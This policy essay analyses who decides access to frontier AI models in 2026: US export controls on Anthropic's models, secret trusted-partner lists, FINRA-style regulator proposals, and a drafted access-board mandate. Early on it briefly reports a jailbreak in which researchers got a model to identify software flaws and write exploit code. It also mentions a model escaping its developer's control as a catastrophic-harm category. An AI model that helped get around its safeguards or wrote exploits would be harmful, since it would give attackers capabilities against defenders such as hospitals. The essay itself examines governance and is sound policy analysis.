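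The concern was a jailbreak, meaning a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. But if it is right, the directive took away a model that Anthropic described as serving hundreds of millions of people, while attackers could still get the same abilities from other models.

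The controls ended in two steps. On June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had withdrawn the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Users got Fable 5 back on July 1.

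By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government wider access to future models before release, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic presents these commitments as voluntary, but they moved a valuable resource from a company to the state while the state had power over the company's main product, and no legislature had voted on the terms.

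### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

On June 25 a source told Axios that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day and said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites another outlet's report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". On July 8, twelve days after the limited release began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

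From this point on, accounts of the government's role contradict each other. CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported on July 17 that the White House was dictating access. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

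That denial may be accurate for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI agreed to a request, but it does not fit what had happened to Mythos 5. Anthropic said publicly that it restored access for some American organisations after "the US government's approval on June 26", and that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners. So the government decided who could use Mythos 5 while export controls were in force. The claim that it must approve every later partner list rests on anonymous sources.

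The administration finished its voluntary framework around August 1 but did not publish it. People briefed on the text told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that various officials would conduct reviews, with no single office in charge, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be. By then about 100 organisations had access under unpublished government criteria, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

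The administration also influenced which governments got access. In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. The institute's director confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it lacked Anthropic's latest model, though he did not blame the White House, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, but administration spokespeople did not immediately respond when Reuters asked (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026).

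### Where matters stood in December

The June export controls had ended long before December 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 to everyone in September but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Access in the life sciences matters for distribution because a drug company may want the model early to beat a rival to a patent, which has little to do with defending networks.

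The government had turned to how companies control their own models. On September 29 six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains that nobody can enforce it in court. At a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these and other dates, none of them for publishing the rules for early access.

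Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute. The task force was created on October 4, 2026, and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

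### The case for restricting access

The security case for some restriction is strong. In its summary of the June order, the House Republican Policy Committee says new models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex attacks with very little human help. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, an attacker needs only one flaw that a hospital hasn't fixed, while the hospital has to fix all of them. Giving defenders access first reduces the attacker's advantage.

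Some of the administration's critics accept much of this. De Mooy calls review before release reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research organisation, says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The security case for secrecy is weaker. De Mooy points out that the government published the key lengths that triggered export rules for encryption but kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, without revealing how it tests models.

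Security also can't explain every choice on the list. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, so even if all 100 or so approved organisations were hospitals, about 59 in 60 hospitals would have been left waiting. Someone chose which defenders to protect first. The order mentions rural hospitals, which suggests they were a priority, but the list hasn't been published, so outsiders can't check whether it includes any.

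### What the critics want

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls made the voluntary framework voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to Anthropic. It describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. It proposes that Congress let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

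The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that seldom agrees with the Center for American Progress about regulation, makes much the same complaint. The executive can remove a model without publishing its reasons or applying set criteria, and a company that does not know the reasons has little to challenge in court. Cato particularly fears that a future administration could punish a developer because officials dislike its model's output.

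David Sacks, who used to run AI policy for Trump, objects to the restrictions themselves, so publishing the criteria would not answer him. He warned that the restrictions could undercut a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Delaying American models does not protect anyone from an attacker who uses a Chinese one, so his argument gained some force in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

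Others think the secrecy helps large companies. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the White House had shown the text to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A large laboratory can then plan a launch around rules that a smaller one has to guess. But according to Axios the framework exempts open models, which anyone can download, so many of the excluded developers would also escape the 30-day review. Incumbents probably gain more as users than as developers. De Mooy calls the approved list "an industrial policy without accountability" and thinks researchers and small firms will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

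Some advocates want an outside body to take part. De Mooy asks for written reasons, a default to release when the review period ends, and an appeal to a different government authority. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress, which would go much further. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but has not explained how it would work.

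### Four questions for each decider

The distributive bar mostly concerns whether voters can remove the people who decide. The people who lose from a decision also need to know why they lost, may need compensation, and need the decision made in time to be useful. The table compares the three alternatives with the access board on all four points.

| Decider | Can voters remove it? | Must it publish reasons? | Can it compensate losers? | Can it act in time? |
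|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | No | No | Its own customers | Yes |
| Elected executive and staff | The president only | Often not, on security matters | With money the legislature approves | Yes |
| Legislature | Yes | No, but it votes in public | Yes | Seldom, for a single model |
| Access board | No | If its statute says so | Only with later access or compute | Yes |

**Companies** do worst on every criterion except speed. Customers can leave a developer they dislike, but this gives no power to a junior accountant whose employer loses clients to a firm with early access. The developer can refund its subscribers but has no reason to compensate her.

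**The executive** is harder for voters to remove than it seems. Voters choose a president on many issues at once, and the Constitution prevents Trump from being elected again, so anyone angry about the trusted partner list can only vote against his party. The officials who do most of the work, such as the director of the National Security Agency, never face voters. British users who lost access to Fable in June had no vote, though they would have none over an American access board either.

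The executive's duty to give reasons is also weak in this field. American agencies must usually explain their decisions and defend them in court, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind export controls, exempts most decisions made under it. So when the government sent Anthropic a letter without reasons, it did not have to break any general rule requiring them.

The executive's main strength is speed. It acted three days after Anthropic released Fable. **Congress** has been far slower. By December 5, the FRONTIER Act had been before it for 135 days without becoming law, more than eleven times as long as GPT-5.6 spent in limited release. A legislature can act in time only if it sets the criterion before the model exists. But it controls taxes and spending, so it alone can decide both who waits for access and how they are compensated.

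A legislature that has that power may not use it. British members of parliament let new rules on drug spending take effect without a vote, and Congress left the choice of Mythos's early users to Anthropic and then to the Commerce Department. Legislatures score well in the table partly because the table describes what they could do.

### Published rules or an elected office

The strongest argument for the access board is that it would give the public more to act on than the arrangement that replaced it, even though voters couldn't dismiss its members. Voters can punish an official for a bad decision only if they learn about the decision and know who made it, which is hard when the criteria are secret and several offices share the work. The board could publish its criteria, explain each refusal and hear appeals. Legislators could amend its statute, and applicants could take it to court.

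One objection is that this compares an ideal board with a real administration. Real independent bodies have also behaved badly. America's communications regulator spent decades inventing its own criteria for radio licences, and the organ transplant network was slow to apply a federal rule against local boundaries. A board could classify its criteria as easily as the White House did. If a president published his criteria instead, the public would know the reasons for his decisions and still be able to vote.

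The reply is right about the comparison. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unfair access decision has a 10 percent chance of coming to light if the criteria are secret and a 90 percent chance if they are public. Suppose also that an exposed elected executive has a 30 percent chance of paying for it, while Congress or a court corrects an exposed board 20 percent of the time. Then the chance that anything happens is:

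| | Secret criteria | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Elected executive | 3% | 27% |
| Independent board | 2% | 18% |

The board's supporters like to compare a board that publishes its criteria with an executive that keeps them secret. The board does six times as well in that comparison, entirely because of publication. With the same degree of openness, the elected executive does better in both columns. Different numbers could reverse this result, for instance if courts corrected the board more often than voters punished a president who cannot run again. The numbers would have to be very different for elections to matter more than publication.

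Transparency is therefore a poor argument for independence, since Congress could pass a law requiring the Commerce Department to publish its criteria. A law would be better than a presidential promise because the next president could quickly withdraw a promise.

The fight between Anthropic and the government is a better argument for independence. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political dispute with the company since February, and had tried to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. The Commerce Department may have acted in June only because of Amazon's report. But even if it had published that reason, some people would have suspected retaliation, and it would have been hard to prove them wrong. They would have less reason to suspect a board whose members the president couldn't dismiss. After the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals, however, Congress may be unable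 to create such a board.

Supporters of the distributive bar can fairly say that none of this refutes them. They argued that elected legislators should make the choice, not that a company or a cabinet secretary should make it in secret. Tucker's worry about shifts in political power applies as much to the imagined favour for one party's campaign as to anything a board might do. But the bar gives legislators a reason to reject an access board without giving them a reason to write the criterion themselves. A senator who votes against the board because it is unelected and does nothing else leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models the government reviews.

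## Dividing the decision between elected and unelected bodies

A legislature can split the access decision with the board, so that elected politicians decide who should gain and experts work out the rest. Governments have tried most ways of dividing decisions like this, in fields from monetary policy to military bases, so there is some evidence of how each one goes wrong.

### Dietsch's remedies for central banks

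Dietsch wanted central banks to stay independent without deciding alone who gains from their policies. One way to do this is to share the decision, with politicians setting a policy's direction and the bank setting its size. Britain came close to this in 2009, when the finance minister authorised the Bank of England to buy up to £150 billion of assets and the Bank's committee decided how much to spend, starting with £75 billion.

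For AGI, legislators could rule that small firms get each new system before large ones, and the board could decide how long the lead should be. This division works when the right lead depends on facts that change with every release, such as how many weeks a small firm needs to install the system. But the length of the lead sometimes matters more than who gets it. A large firm would hardly notice a delay of five days, but it might lose several clients over a delay of fifty. If the board always sets the longest lead the statute allows, legislators have probably left it the more important decision.

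Politicians and experts can also share a decision by sitting on a joint committee. This is most useful when each side holds some of the necessary powers, for example when the board decides who waits and the finance ministry could pay them for waiting. The drawback is that each side can blame the other for an unpopular result. Britain's Treasury sends an official to the Bank of England's interest-rate meetings who may speak but not vote, so it remains clear who made the decision. A joint committee has failed if the minister's side wins every disagreement, because the experts then add credibility to its decisions without influencing them.

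Dietsch also suggests writing a weight for distribution into the body's mandate. Legislators could set an elasticity of 1, so that a dollar counts half as much in a region with twice the income. The board could apply the weight only to gains it can measure in money, which rules out many uses in medicine and defence. The next government could also easily change the weight, as happened soon after the United States adopted a figure of 1.4. If outsiders can't reproduce the board's ranking from its published figures, its staff may have adjusted the estimates until they got the answer they wanted.

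The last remedy leaves the unelected body free to pursue its main goal and corrects the results through taxes and benefits. Once a decision shifts more than a set amount between groups, the government taxes the winners and pays the losers without a further vote. Nobody has to predict who will lose, but the government must be able to find the losers, and money must be able to help them. If the compensation fund collected plenty but paid few claims, that would suggest it was not reaching the losers.

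The payments should be automatic because promises of later compensation are unreliable. For decades, American workers who lost their jobs to imports could get retraining and income support under the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme. Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse in 2022, but the trade agreements stayed in force.

Two American proposals pair AI with a fiscal correction, but neither has a trigger of this kind. Senator Mark Warner wants a National Workforce Transition Fund to pay for retraining and employer grants with revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In California, an expert panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to safety auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud meant to give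 people equitable access to AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

The Californian surcharge would raise money for a good purpose, but its design is slightly perverse because developers would pay less if they cut back on auditing. At a hypothetical rate of 10 percent, a developer that spent $10 million on audits would pay CalCompute $1 million, however many workers its model displaced. A levy on early users' profits would follow the gains more closely.

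### Formulas, auctions and package votes

Allocation formulas suit goods that the board can divide among a known set of applicants, such as public compute. They cost little to run and are easy to check, but they get out of date. Britain's Treasury adopted the Barnett formula in the late 1970s as a stopgap for sharing changes in public spending among Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It has lasted more than four decades, although Joel Barnett, the minister it is named after, came to think it unfair. Signs that a formula is failing include applicants reorganising themselves to get a bigger share and money bypassing the formula, as India's politically steered plan grants bypassed the expert commission's transfers.

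Auctions suit goods whose value to the buyer is close to their value to everyone else, and legislators can decide in advance who shares the proceeds. A 2006 law, for example, sends four coastal states 37.5 percent of qualifying revenue from offshore oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. In the accountancy example, the firm would pay up to $5 million for its head start and its rivals would lose $3 million. If competition pushed the price to $5 million, a law that gave the rivals 60 percent of it would cover their loss.

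The price might not get that high. A firm only has to outbid the next bidder, so with one strong bidder the price could fall to $1 million and the rivals would get $600,000. Legislators should worry if the same few companies keep winning, or if winners resell their access at a large profit.

**Votes on a package** suit decisions that badly hurt a few places and would otherwise lead legislators to trade favours. American military base closures are the best-known case. A 1977 law had put so many conditions on closing a base that the Defense Department closed no major one for about a decade. Under a 1990 law, the Defense Secretary drew up a list using published criteria, and an independent commission held hearings and could change the list. The president then had to accept or return the whole list. An accepted list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days.

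Congress had less control over base closures than its power to vote on them might suggest. A list took effect unless Congress rejected it, and the president could veto a rejection, so opponents might have needed two-thirds of both houses. Congress never rejected a list, and in 2005 the House defeated a motion to do so by 324 votes to 85. Members whose towns lost a base could vote against the list, tell their voters so, and still see the closures go ahead.

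Two things went wrong. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the commission's list but tried to keep jobs at two large bases, in California and Texas, by moving their work to private contractors. Many members of Congress saw this as electioneering, and there was no further round until 2005. In that round, Congress voted on a package whose figures it couldn't check, and government auditors later cut the estimated savings over twenty years from about $36 billion to about $10 billion.

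A package vote would work for an annual plan to divide compute but badly for individual AGI releases, because 45 days is a quarter of the board's 180 days.

Expiry dates suit new powers whose effects nobody can predict. They force legislators to reconsider those powers, but they also weaken the commitment that may have justified delegation. A hospital, for example, can't plan around a rule that might lapse next spring. Renewal involves a real review only if legislators ask who gained from the power.

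Legislative override is best kept for rare, large mistakes. It is hard to use in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an official decision with a vote of one house and must instead pass a law, which the president may veto. A 1996 statute speeds up laws that overturn agency rules, but Congress used it successfully only once in its first twenty years. Override also favours those who have lobbyists to contest decisions that go against them. If only large companies ever get decisions reversed, override gives them a second chance without protecting the public.

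### A private regulator for AI companies

In 2026, several people proposed a regulator for the most powerful AI models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which must join and fund it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

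Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his version in July. According to Claims Journal, a board of independent technical experts would review models under federal oversight and work with government laboratories on tests for cyberattacks and biological threats. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry so that the body could afford world-class staff and enough compute. His plan covers safety testing, not choosing customers. But Thomas finds rough agreement among the proposals that the body should set the standards a model must meet before deployment. Experts would then decide how safe a model has to be, and legislators should keep that part of safety testing for themselves.

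Google had adopted the FINRA structure in a June white paper. It wanted the rules to cover foreign models. In the long run, it wanted each country to test its own firms' models and accept other countries' approvals. That would avoid much duplicate testing, but it could shut out developers in countries without a trusted testing body.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third version, in which a regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal said it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the commission would do. The plan would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks want early access to powerful models to find their own weaknesses first, so a role in setting standards could also let them influence how long everyone else waits for access.

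Thomas's design is the most detailed. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for internal use by their developers. Most members of the governing board would have no business ties to the industry, and only the board could remove its members. Thomas sees this as a way to recover some independence now that presidents can dismiss the heads of agencies. But a private board that neither voters nor the president can remove is about as far from elected control as a regulator can get. The industry could also block a critic's appointment, because new independent members would need the support of a majority of the industry's members as well as a majority of the existing independent ones. A government supervisor would have to approve every rule, and elected politicians would have to make the distributive choices at that stage.

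The design includes several such choices, even though the body would never rank safe users. American companies could use a foreign open model only if it met domestic requirements. A start-up that relies on a cheap Chinese model might lose it, or have to pay for tests that a bank could easily afford. Thomas would reduce this burden by having the supervisor test some models at public expense.

The budget would come from a levy on compute providers, who would pass it on to customers. Thomas wants the statute to set the levy's minimum and maximum as percentages of spending on compute. If customers spend $100 billion a year and the limits are 0.1 and 0.5 percent, the body could collect between $100 million and $500 million with its supervisor's approval. Narrower limits would leave more of that choice to Congress.

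### OpenAI's blueprint and two rival bills

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small testing office in the Commerce Department, rather than creating a powerful new regulator. Once the center had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. The center would recommend changes but could not approve or block releases. Developers would publish its findings and explain how they had responded. If the center missed its legal deadline, they could release the model without penalty.

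OpenAI's blueprint says that democratic processes, not any single laboratory, should decide how fast AI advances. It gives the centre the job of informing that decision but doesn't say which elected body would make it, or how. It keeps unelected experts out of distributive choices but lets the developer, which is also unelected, choose when to release each model and who gets it first.

The deadline makes the centre's budget very important. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre, which has since changed its name, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Thomas puts the annual pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million, so the whole budget would cover ten of them, with nothing left for computers. A government that wanted less testing could leave the centre short of staff and let the deadlines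 pass, without changing the law.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, has a similar deadline but more force. Developers would submit models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. They could go ahead if the government ran out of time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The recommendations could turn a safety review into a decision about who benefits from access, for example if the agency recommended releasing a model to banks a month before anyone else.

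Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic, with over 50 people dead or badly hurt or losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. This proposal leaves less to officials' judgement than any of the others. It also suits developers, because the government would have to prove its case while the model was on the market or about to be.

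| Proposal | Can the tester stop a release? | Who sets the acceptable risk? | Who picks early users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Standards apply before release | The expert body | Developer |
| Treasury plan | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thomas | Yes | The private body, with the supervisor's approval | Developer |
| OpenAI | No | Developer, after a public evaluation | Developer |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, until the deadline | National Security Agency | Developer, subject to recommendations |
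| Anthropic | Only through a judge | Congress | Developer |

Judging by the published details, none of these bodies would rank safe users. Tucker could approve of that. But the accountant whose employer loses clients to a favoured customer is no better off, because each proposal still lets the developer choose among safe users, as Anthropic did when it picked the first users of Mythos in April 2026.

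### Where the proposals stood in December

No regulator of this kind existed by early December 2026. The administration circulated a draft order to create one in August, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk had spoken to Trump against one plan for an industry-funded regulator. Musk had praised Hassabis's recommendations in July. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a House committee in September that large laboratories must not capture the regulator.

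Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to set up a standards body themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026) reports that it would support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big laboratories of forming a "cartel". His complaint is about distribution, since a rule that costs every developer the same amount hurts small ones most.

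The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September doesn't fill the gap. It names no supervising agency and has no penalties, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. CNA reports that the companies promised at a December 3 meeting with officials to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. They can pass a bill in the House, but are 31 votes short of overriding a veto there and 11 short in the Senate. California could move sooner. Newsom's panel wants state officials to have the power to order an emergency shutdown, and suggests they might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. State legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

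### A mandate for the access board

None of these proposals includes a rule for choosing among safe users, so a legislature that wants the access board would have to write one itself. A workable mandate might read as follows.

1. The legislature lists the harms that count, sets the highest acceptable chance of each, and states how sure the board must be that a system is below it.
2. The board tests each new system against that list within 60 days, in the order in which developers submit them. It publishes its results, except for details that would help an attacker. It ignores effects on jobs, prices and profits.
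3. If the board misses the deadline, a minister may extend it once, by 30 days, and must explain why to the legislature. After that the developer may release the system.
4. If a system is safe only in careful hands, the board publishes the precautions that users must take and admits everyone who takes them.
5. All safe users get the system on the same day. If there isn't enough computing power, hospitals and emergency services go first, and the board draws lots among the rest every 30 days, putting the losers of one draw at the front of the next.
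6. The legislature sets the formula for dividing public compute, and the board estimates the figures that go into it.
7. In an emergency a minister may divert up to 5 of the 100 units for 30 days, and must publish who received them and why.
8. The board reports each year on who gained and who lost. If its decisions cost any region or occupation more than $50 million, the finance ministry pays compensation from a fund that the legislature has already filled.
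9. Clauses 5 and 6 expire after three years unless the legislature renews them.

The numbers are illustrative, and another legislature might put schools or small firms first in clause 5. In either case, legislators choose the order, and the board loses its power to rank safe users by "where it does most good". That power was the part that failed Tucker's conditions and would probably be unlawful in Germany.

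The minister's role is deliberately small. Emergencies need speed and somebody whom voters can blame, but banks and drug companies would heavily lobby a minister who had a free hand over early access. Clause 3 is the most debatable. Releasing a system because the board was slow rewards anyone who can cut the board's funding, but forbidding release until the board finishes would let a government ban a system by cutting that funding. Requiring a minister to sign the extension at least makes a named person responsible for the delay. A legislature more worried about disasters than about delay should choose the stricter default.

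The American ruling on dismissals would also matter less under this mandate than for the original board, because a president who replaced the members would gain control only over measurements and lotteries. A dishonest measurement could still get a favoured model approved.

### Sharing out the 100 units

Under clause 6, the board would tell legislators before the vote how much each way of dividing the compute among the three regions that applied would yield. Giving everything to the richest region would yield $500 million, giving each region equal units $400 million, and giving each an equal gain about $383 million. If the legislature chose equal gains, the richest region would get about 26 units, the middle one 32 and the poorest 43.

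Legislators don't have to name a distributional weight to do this, but their choice implies one. In weighted dollars, equal gains do better than equal units only if the elasticity is above about 0.37. The board should tell legislators this, in case they don't accept the weight their choice implies.

The poorest region then claims that a unit yields only $2.5 million there, not the $3 million the board estimated. Under an equal-gains formula, a region with a lower yield gets more units. If the board agreed, the region's share would rise from 42.6 units to 47.1, and the other two regions would lose 4.5 units between them. The board compares the claim with last year's results and keeps its estimate. The region can ask a court whether the board followed its published method, but not whether equal gains was the right goal.

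So the officials can still move 4.5 units, worth about $13.5 million to the poorest region, whereas without the formula they could have moved all 100. The richest region will complain that equalizing gains costs the country $117 million in output compared with giving that region all 100 units. The board can confirm the figure, but the region has to take the complaint to the legislators who chose the formula.

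If a cyberattack then led the minister to lend 5 units to a power company, each region would have 5 percent less for a month. The power company's rivals might call the loan a favour, and they would know which minister was responsible for it.

### Safety decisions also have winners and losers

Delaying a system's release by a month for testing harms people who are waiting for its benefits and protects people it might harm, so how long to test is not a purely technical question for the board. Suppose a system would save the lives of 20 patients a month but could also help somebody carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. The chance of such an attack is 2 percent if the developer releases the system today, and each month of testing and repairs halves that chance.

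Twenty patients die for each month of testing. The first month prevents 100 expected deaths from an attack, the second 50, the third 25 and the fourth 12.5. If every death counts the same, the board should stop after three months, when the risk is down to 0.25 percent. If a patient's death counts twice as much as a death from an attack, the board should stop after two months, at 0.5 percent. If a patient's death counts half as much, the board should stop after four months, at 0.125 percent.

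The legislature can therefore express how it weighs patients' interests against attack victims' as a limit on risk, as clause 1 requires. Once the legislature has chosen 0.25 percent, the board only has to determine when the system meets that limit, without weighing one group against the other.

But a single limit won't suit every system. If a better system could save 60 patients a month, testing should stop after one month, at a risk of 1 percent, because a second month would prevent 50 deaths while 60 patients died waiting for the system. Holding that system to the 0.25 percent limit would prevent 75 deaths, but 120 patients would die waiting. The board could adjust the limit to each system's benefits, but then it would be weighing the two groups again, as officials would under the FRONTIER Act. It would be better to add a tenth clause that lets a minister approve an exception after the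 board has published its estimates of the lives at stake on both sides.

Measurement causes a harder problem. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, because how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the board's best estimate after three months is 0.25 percent, but the true risk could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.5 percent. If the board goes by its best estimate, it releases the system, but if it wants the whole range under the limit, it tests for another month and 20 more patients die. Legislators can settle this by stating how sure the board must be, but they can't settle every judgement made during testing, such as which attackers to imitate, how long to let them try and which odd results to throw out.

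Nobody can measure a 0.25 percent chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so testers would have to infer it from results they can see, such as those of the volunteer trials for pathogens. Two honest experts could disagree by a factor of ten about what those results imply for real deaths. In the example, each halving of the risk takes a month, so that disagreement could change the delay by more than three months. The board's technical opinion could then affect patients more than the legislature's choice of whether to count their deaths double.

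The division works best when the people who wait for a system are also the people its release would put at risk. A country that delays a system for three months to reduce its own risk of a pandemic is adopting something close to an efficiency policy, and nearly everyone might agree to it beforehand. Dividing the decision is much harder when patients in one country wait so that a power grid in another stays safe. Somebody then has to decide how much foreigners' safety counts, and a board of biologists and security engineers has no special claim to make that decision.

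Some distributive effects of safety rules are easier to reduce. If the precautions in clause 4 cost $200,000, a bank can easily afford them, but a five-person accountancy practice will have to do without the system. The board shouldn't lower the standard for small firms, since an attacker could get in through them just as well, but the legislature could pay part of their costs. A delay also protects translators' jobs for a few more months. Clause 2 stops the board from counting that as a benefit, because otherwise it could slow automation for as long as it wanted to and claim it was doing so for safety.

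Splitting the decision can therefore take from the board nearly all deliberate choices about who gains, along with the main choice between delay and danger, but the board's errors and the many small judgements in its tests will still affect the outcome. The board can publish those judgements, and legislators can revise the limit when they see which groups keep losing. But compensation comes too late for a patient who dies during the fourth month of testing, so legislators have to set a maximum wait for such patients before knowing who they will be.
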